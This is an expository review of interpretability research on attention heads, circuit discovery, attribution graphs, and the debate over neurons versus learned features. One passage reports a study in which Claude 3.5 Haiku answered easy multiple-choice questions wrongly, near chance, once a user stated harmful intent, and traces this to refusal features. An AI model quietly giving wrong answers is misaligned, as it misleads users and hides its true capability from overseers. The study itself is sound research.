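Heads in large models are often harder to describe. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for inspecting them and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the heads studied performs a looser form of induction. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its QK circuit matched the two words by sound. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, just as an ordinary induction head would.

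Another head had three unrelated functions. Earlier work had linked it to measuring the width of a line of text, and it also connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". The team's analysis of individual examples suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

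A third case shows why researchers often have to study several heads together. Luger and colleagues gave the model 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, a particular head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, so the two words alone would not explain the attention between them. Cases like this are relevant to a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

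### The indirect-object circuit

Circuit analysis treats a model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections through which one component's output affects another. Each component can influence any later layer directly because it adds its output to the residual stream. A circuit is the part of this graph that produces a particular behaviour.

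Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced such a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

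A simple procedure can solve the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that implement roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class of heads | Attention in the example | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From "went" to the first "John" | Copy information about John to the next token |
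| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From "to" to the second "John" | Change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to John |
| Name mover | From "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | From "to" to the names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
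| Backup name mover | Varies | Copy the name when the regular name movers have been ablated |

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the model's output. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from the second sentence, but only along the path to a chosen component. Ordinary patching also changes every later head that uses the output, which makes it hard to distinguish direct from indirect effects. With path patching, they first found the heads that affected the logits directly, then those that affected these heads' queries, and so on back towards the names.

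The researchers also tested what each class of head does. To check that name movers copy names, they applied the heads' OV circuits to the activations at various names. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one identifying the name to avoid and one pointing to its position. The position signal had the larger effect.

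Wang and colleagues used three criteria to evaluate the circuit as a whole:

- *Faithfulness* measures whether the circuit performs like the full model. They replaced all the other heads with their average activations on the sentences with three names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of it.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference.
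- *Minimality* requires every head to matter. For each head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, though it did worse on completeness. The 26-head circuit also leaves out part of the computation, because the team didn't analyse the MLPs. The model could not do the task when the team removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

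The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John, the wrong name, reduced the error rate to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

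### Automating the search

Finding the circuit in GPT-2 small took many rounds of manual patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide such work into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, then decides which components count as nodes, and finally patches activations to remove everything irrelevant. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works as follows:

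1. It starts with the complete graph at the output node.
2. It replaces the activation on one incoming edge with the activation from a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour.
3. It measures how much further this moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones. If the change is below a threshold chosen by the researcher, it deletes the edge permanently.
4. After testing all edges into a node, it moves to an earlier node and repeats the process.

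One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On other tasks, its success depended heavily on the settings. For two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from other prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A researcher studying an unknown circuit would have no correct answer to show which setting was right.

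Patching is also slow, because each edge needs its own run of the model. With 100 prompts and 32,000 edges, testing every edge once on each prompt takes 3.2 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in an activation:

estimated change in score = (e_patched − e_normal) · gradient at e_normal

Here e is the activation on one edge. For each pair of prompts, the estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to every edge and kept the edges with the largest values. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched the ones people had found more closely than ACDC's circuits did.

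However, its individual estimates were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, while a patch may change an activation a lot. Suppose the score changes by 2t − t² as an activation moves from its normal value (t = 0) to its patched value (t = 1). The gradient at the start is 2, so the method predicts a change of 2, but the actual change is 1. A later variant averages the gradients at several points between the two values, which gives the correct answer in this example. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that this kind of averaging makes circuits more faithful.

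Syed and colleagues recommend using the fast estimate to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest. They also note that the comparison assumes the human-made circuits are correct, though these are imperfect.

### Attribution graphs

When the nodes of a circuit are whole attention heads and MLP layers, each node may do many unrelated things. Attribution graphs use dictionary features as nodes instead, so a node can represent something as specific as Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph for a single prompt.

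**Replace the MLPs.** The researcher first trains transcoders on the language model. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but its decoder predicts the output of an MLP layer instead of rebuilding the input:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

predicted MLP output = W_dec a

Here x is the activation in the residual stream and a is the list of feature strengths. With SAEs, the MLP's nonlinear neurons would lie between the features of one layer and the next, so one feature's effect on another would depend on the rest of the activation. Transcoder features replace those neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers, which makes the circuits simpler. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

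The researcher runs the original model on the prompt, records its attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input, and holds both fixed. Any difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output becomes an "error node", which has no interpretation. With these corrections, the replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but it may use a different mechanism. Without them, it is much less accurate. On an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token for only half of a set of test prompts.

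**Compute the influences.** Because the attention patterns are fixed, features affect each other linearly. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the sum of all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The influences on a feature sum to its value before JumpReLU. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 1.2 from "Texas", 1.0 from "say a capital" and −0.3 from everything else. The total is 1.9, so the feature is active. It needs both inputs, because the total would fall to 0.7 without "Texas" and to 0.9 without "say a capital".

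Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and preserves about 80% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers label the remaining features and combine those with the same role into "supernodes". For a prompt about the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different uses of the word "digital". The team treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered for producing the acronym. Automatic grouping did not work well enough, so each graph still takes people considerable work.

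The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the model fixed during these interventions, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects on other features will appear. This makes some of the tests less informative, so the team gives the most weight to effects on the model's final output.

### The Dallas circuit

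Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt has two main branches. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which prepare the model to name a capital city. Both branches lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

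The researchers tested the branches by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model stopped answering with capitals.

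The most direct test was to change the intermediate step. The researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and identified its "California" features. They then inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this answer, so the experiment is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the state. The same exchange worked with some places that are not US states, but these needed a stronger intervention.

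The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Explaining attention with features

Because attention patterns are frozen, these graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended to a particular token. For some prompts, this is the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph showed little more than a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output.

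Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with SAEs. Replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction, a sum of features with strengths a and directions v, turns the score formula into

score(i, j) ≈ Σₘ Σₙ aₘ aₙ (vₘᵀ W_QK vₙ)

Here m runs over the features at the current token and n over those at the token the head may attend to. Each term in the sum measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The exact score also includes terms for the SAE's bias and reconstruction error.

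In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied "Sally" attended more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The team tested this by suppressing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it affected those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem differently, by splitting a head's query-key space into a few interpretable parts.

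A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used feature pairs to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to some users. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

They considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changed which answer the model represented as correct, but a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The second was that attention heads selected the right answer and a later component reversed the choice. The attention patterns ruled this out, since the heads that normally copy the correct answer often attended to the wrong one.

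The evidence favoured the remaining explanation, that features related to refusal interfered with those heads. One such feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When it appeared in a head's query and a "harm detection" feature in the key, the pair lowered the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Steering against this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Limiting the change to the queries of some heads in the middle layers gave the same result, which is stronger evidence that the effect works through attention.

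However, this explanation is incomplete. Suppressing harm detection at the correct answer did not consistently fix the errors, as it should have if that were the whole problem. Making the wrong answer look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. The heads' usual label, "answer selection", is also too narrow. When Luger and colleagues studied one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that the head more generally copies content the model has marked as relevant.

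### One toolkit

The harm-pressure study used dictionary features to identify what the heads responded to, attention analysis to locate the interference, and steering to test the explanation. Many modern circuits are also built from features found by SAEs or related methods, although some researchers build them from neurons. SAEs and circuit analysis are therefore often used together rather than as alternatives, and a poor dictionary can weaken any circuit built on it.

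Attribution graphs usually explain a logit, so they may miss a concept that the model represents but does not express. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built graphs that explain a probe's score instead. On Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, they trained a probe to detect toxic text and compared its graphs with logit graphs for the same prompts. Ablating the features found only in the probe's graphs lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any of the model's next tokens. Ablating the features found only in the logit graphs changed every next token but left the probe's average score almost the same, at 101.8.

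The two kinds of graph also shared some features. For toxicity, ablating these features lowered the probe's score to 36.5 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. A circuit that explained only the model's output would therefore include some of the features behind the probe's score and miss others. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe's graphs also changed the next token in 25% of cases.

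## The argument for learned features instead of neurons

Attribution graphs and many other recent circuits use dictionary features as their parts, although every MLP layer already has units of its own, the neurons. Researchers train SAEs and transcoders to replace neurons because of an argument with five steps:

1. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons.
2. Single neurons therefore mix unrelated concepts, and attention heads may do the same.
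3. Each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and only a few concepts are active at once.
4. Sparse dictionary learning can recover these directions from activations.
5. The recovered features are therefore better units of explanation than neurons.

For several years, most of the field accepted that neurons each respond to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic published measurements that cast doubt on this. They used far larger language models than the one-layer model in which Bricken and colleagues had compared neurons with features.

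### More concepts than neurons

Overlapping directions let a model store more concepts but cause errors, so training should produce them only when the benefit outweighs the errors. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic studied this trade-off in very small networks. Bricken and colleagues summarise the result as showing that superposition can arise naturally during training if the useful concepts are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present.

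To see why, suppose a network has one number in which to store two concepts, each independently present with probability p and strength 1. If it stores one concept and ignores the other, its average squared error is p. If it stores one as +1 and the other as −1, it recovers either concept perfectly when it occurs alone but loses both when they occur together, because they cancel. The average squared error is then 2p². With p = 0.1, sharing the number reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02. If p is above 0.5, sharing increases the error.

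At Cornell University, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* how far this kind of sharing can go. They distinguish between storing concepts as directions and being able to read them with a linear probe:

Linear representation: x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility: |bᵢ · x − zᵢ| < ε for every concept i

Here x is the activation, zᵢ is the strength of concept i, aᵢ is the direction that represents it, bᵢ is the direction of the probe that reads it, and ε is the largest acceptable error. Suppose a layer has d neurons and stores m concepts, of which at most k are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that, up to constants that depend on ε, k² log m neurons are enough for linear accessibility and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. According to older results in compressed sensing, k log(m/k) neurons are enough if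 the method of reading is nonlinear.

The k² comes from interference. A probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept, in proportion to the overlap bᵢ · aⱼ. With ten active concepts and an acceptable error of 0.2, keeping every overlap below 0.02 is enough. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a great many can meet this limit. But halving the permitted overlap takes about four times as many dimensions.

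A layer can therefore hold exponentially more concepts than it has neurons, provided that few are active at once. Under the k² log m formula, increasing the number of concepts from a thousand to a million only doubles the sufficient number of neurons, while increasing the number active at once from 10 to 20 quadruples it. Much of the evidence on whether trained language models use this capacity has come from examining their neurons.

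### Neurons that mix concepts

Two projects in 2023 found neurons very hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, of the AI startup Goodfire, recounts both in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used automated labelling and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

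By contrast, Bricken and colleagues judged the typical feature in their SAE to be interpretable. They also found features that had specific causal effects but did not correspond to any single neuron. An attention head can also serve several functions. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helped with line widths, years and long words.

A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is one possible explanation for it. For example, a model could store two concepts in two neurons along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), and both neurons would respond to both concepts.

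Bricken and colleagues discovered another exception when they tried to build models without superposition. They went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they considered a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct next token:

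- If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The team concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully interpretable language models, and turned to SAEs. An SAE minimises squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward mixed units in this way.

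The exceptions make mixed neurons weaker evidence for superposition, but the practical case for SAEs still holds, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to use in an explanation, whatever the cause.

### Directions, and few of them at once

The success of linear probes and steering supports the idea that models represent concepts as directions. So does older work in which adding and subtracting word vectors gave meaningful results. If the idea holds strictly, lengthening a vector without changing its direction should strengthen the concept it represents, and the sum of two vectors should represent both concepts.

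John Hewitt of Columbia University found violations of both rules. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), he trained one steering vector that made a model perform four tasks when he added it at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each made the model perform one task, but whose sum made it perform an unrelated third task. Hewitt accepts that probes and additive steering often work well, but advises researchers to test each intervention instead of assuming linearity.

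Hewitt trained his vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble the directions that SAEs find in ordinary activations. But they do show that a feature's effect at one strength does not reliably predict its effect at another.

There is less direct evidence that only a few concepts are active at once. Bricken and colleagues drew on a long-standing hypothesis that many of the factors behind natural data are sparse, and on the features that researchers had already identified. They acknowledged that researchers had limited understanding of which features language models contain. Garg and colleagues assumed sparsity in their theorems, on the intuition that any text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts.

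### From directions to units of explanation

An SAE has to work out the strengths of thousands of features from an activation that has fewer numbers than there are features. Without sparsity, this problem would have no unique solution, and even with sparsity, finding the exact answer can take an impractical amount of computation. An SAE's encoder therefore approximates the answer with a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinear function.

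The shortcut limits what an SAE can recover. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of concepts it can read. The encoder for each SAE feature has this form, so it faces nearly the same k² limit as a linear probe. A simple MLP neuron also has this form, which supports Bricken and colleagues' decision to avoid stronger algorithms.

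Even perfect recovery would not show that features are the right units. Bricken and colleagues proposed three further requirements: people should be able to understand when a feature is active, its effects on later layers should fit that interpretation, and the features together should account for much of what the layer does. Since SAE training does not use a feature's effects on the output, those effects can serve as an independent check. The team took no position on whether a model really consists of features or they are a convenient description.

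Even a good dictionary of features is not enough for reading a model's weights like a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, examines one difficulty. Researchers can calculate a "virtual weight" that measures how strongly one feature would directly affect another. But features in different layers affect each other through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their connections overlap as well. Some virtual weights are therefore large even though the connection is useless or even harms the model's predictions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

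### Circuits built from neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, reported that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had often compared SAE features with an MLP layer's output, after the layer's second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves instead, their circuits became about 100 times smaller.

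The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model had to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. When they used a standard method to estimate the effects, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

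A method called RelP closed this gap. It replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same result on the current prompt, then calculates all the effects in a single backward pass instead of the standard method's ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Small groups of neurons also linked cities to their states in prompts like the Dallas one, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

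Unlike a learned dictionary, a circuit of neurons needs no extra training and has no error nodes, since the neurons are part of the original model. But you can't tell from a circuit's size whether each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that helps with verb agreement in these sentences could do something unrelated in other texts.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire and Imperial College London, looked for groups of neurons that recur in ordinary text. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they identified the most influential neurons for each of ten million prompts and grouped those that often appeared together. They then tested the groups on new prompts, either removing a group or keeping it and removing almost all other neurons in the same layers.

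One group has six neurons, in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The team measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except four that matter for many kinds of text, gave only 0.053.

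Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, because the others could compensate. A researcher who ablated them one at a time might therefore have concluded that none of them mattered.

Such groups explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for 12 or more of the model's 32 layers. Common phrases made up 42.3% of the groups the team classified, and retrieval and computation made up 3.7%. The team notes that its method could have missed many groups, especially because it considers only the last token of each prompt.

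### One main job per neuron

Cammarata's claim is broader than those in the circuit studies. He argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, including examples he had helped to find. One was the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1, which he now thinks detects a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

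Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, smaller versions should have had more neurons that responded to unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. These results are strong evidence against superposition in this image model, but they don't settle the question for language models.

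Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and he calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as one function that grew offshoots, a process he calls recursive generalisation, but a rater who saw only the final neuron might count two functions. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the rater includes, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

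Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's and Cammarata's estimates could both be right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of weights combine them.

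### Strong and weak activations

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, gives a reason to discount weak activations. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So when a neuron responds weakly to many things, most of those responses may matter little to the model's predictions.

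The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had a single group, or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron responded mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. From the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing between closely related passages, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values back into the neuron's model repaired 73% of what the team considered the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

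*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

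According to the reply, the original test left untouched the one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the Goodfire model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. Its neurons are still sparse by this measure, but an explanation would have to cover more of them than the 7.8% figure suggests. inneratom-ai did not test whether each neuron has one main job.

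The results may also depend on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), posted by the user testingthewaters, asks whether the Goodfire results hold for nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns a model must learn within the prompt. An interpretability method is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, so success on familiar text may overstate the method's usefulness.

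### What a neuron detects and what it adds

The earlier ratings of neurons were largely about what activates them. Jasmine Shone, who worked at Anthropic through its Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap, also at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its output may be simpler than the range of texts that activate it.

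*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both cases, although it looks polysemantic because the two topics have little in common. An automated description of the texts that activated the neuron didn't mention the name.

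Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could be active in many unrelated contexts without contributing two unrelated concepts at once, so the result is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to mixtures of inputs. But it undermines the conclusion that such neurons have no simple function.

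They also found that recalling a fact involves many neurons. Changing a model's answer usually meant changing many of them, though most represented something related to the fact. Explaining a single answer may still require combining many neurons, even if each is easy to understand.

Other recent work still finds polysemantic neurons. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) reports that few neurons in a middle layer of Qwen3.8-27B were specific to one topic, language or abstract pattern. Most contributed to many topics, languages and patterns, and only the full set of active neurons distinguished a topic from an abstract pattern. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition and other limits on how models represent concepts. Anthropic researchers have used both approaches. In August, Turner and colleagues treated neurons as polysemantic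 and used dictionary learning to separate their functions. Three months later, Shone and Dunlap argued for studying neurons directly.

The disagreement may also be partly about where superposition occurs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Linda Linsefors argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She writes that there is more need for compression in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also cites a result from a method that splits a model's weights into parts, in which the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons.

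If Linsefors is right, researchers could often study MLP layers without first training an SAE. They would still need probes, SAEs or another way to find directions in the residual stream, where no single number has a special role.

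## Cost at scale: computing, labels and human hours

Researchers have to train, store and run an SAE, whereas neurons and attention heads come with the model. But training is only part of what a method costs, and a method that needs no training can still take up a great deal of a researcher's time. Four costs matter as models grow:

- *Set-up* is the computing and storage that a method needs once for each language model, before anyone studies a particular concept or behaviour.
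- *Running cost* is the extra computing for each token or prompt once the method is in use.
- *Labelled data* means the examples or prompts that someone has to collect or write for each concept or behaviour.
- *Inspection time* is the time that a person or an AI agent spends on each finding, including the time to check it.

The operation counts below are for a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

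| Method | Set-up | Running cost | Labelled data | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Almost none | About 8,000 operations per token | A few to thousands of examples for each concept | Short, because the researcher chose the concept in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hours of computing for one layer of a small model, far more for a whole suite | About 1 billion operations per token and layer | None for training, a few prompts to find a concept | Seconds to read a feature's label, longer to check it |
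| Attention-head analysis | None | One extra run of the model for each head and prompt tested | A set of matched prompts for each behaviour | Grows with the number of heads and prompts |
| Circuit analysis | None with heads or neurons, hundreds or thousands of hours with transcoders | About one backward pass for each active feature in a graph | One prompt for each graph, and others for testing it | One to two hours for a successful graph, plus validation |

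### Training the dictionaries

In early 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on large commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The shares of dead features were 2%, 35% and 65%. The largest SAE therefore had eight times as many features as the 4-million-feature one, but only about four times as many live features. In the same year, Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens.

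More recent open releases have smaller dictionaries but cover every layer of several models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer in Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models with two SAEs per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs and about 37 million features.

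| Language models | Year | Features per dictionary | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 1, 4 and 34 million | The middle layer |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 16 million | One layer, five-sixths of the way through |
| Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27 billion parameters | 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | All, but the largest dictionaries at only four layers |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models up to 35 billion parameters | 2026 | 32,000 to 128,000 | All |

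A single SAE for a small model is cheap by comparison. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 131,072 features on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 4 billion tokens. The SAE has 1.07 billion weights, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in total. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, running at half its maximum speed, training would take about 14 hours, and running the language model to produce the activations would take another 36. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the total is about $150. Training SAEs for all 32 layers would take about 460 hours, but the language model would still only have to process the text once. Real projects cost more because researchers usually train several versions to find good settings.

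The computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows faster than the size of its dictionary. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly with the number of features to the power of 0.65. A dictionary ten times as large would then need 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computing. They expect this relationship to stop holding eventually, because each feature would have less text to learn from. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

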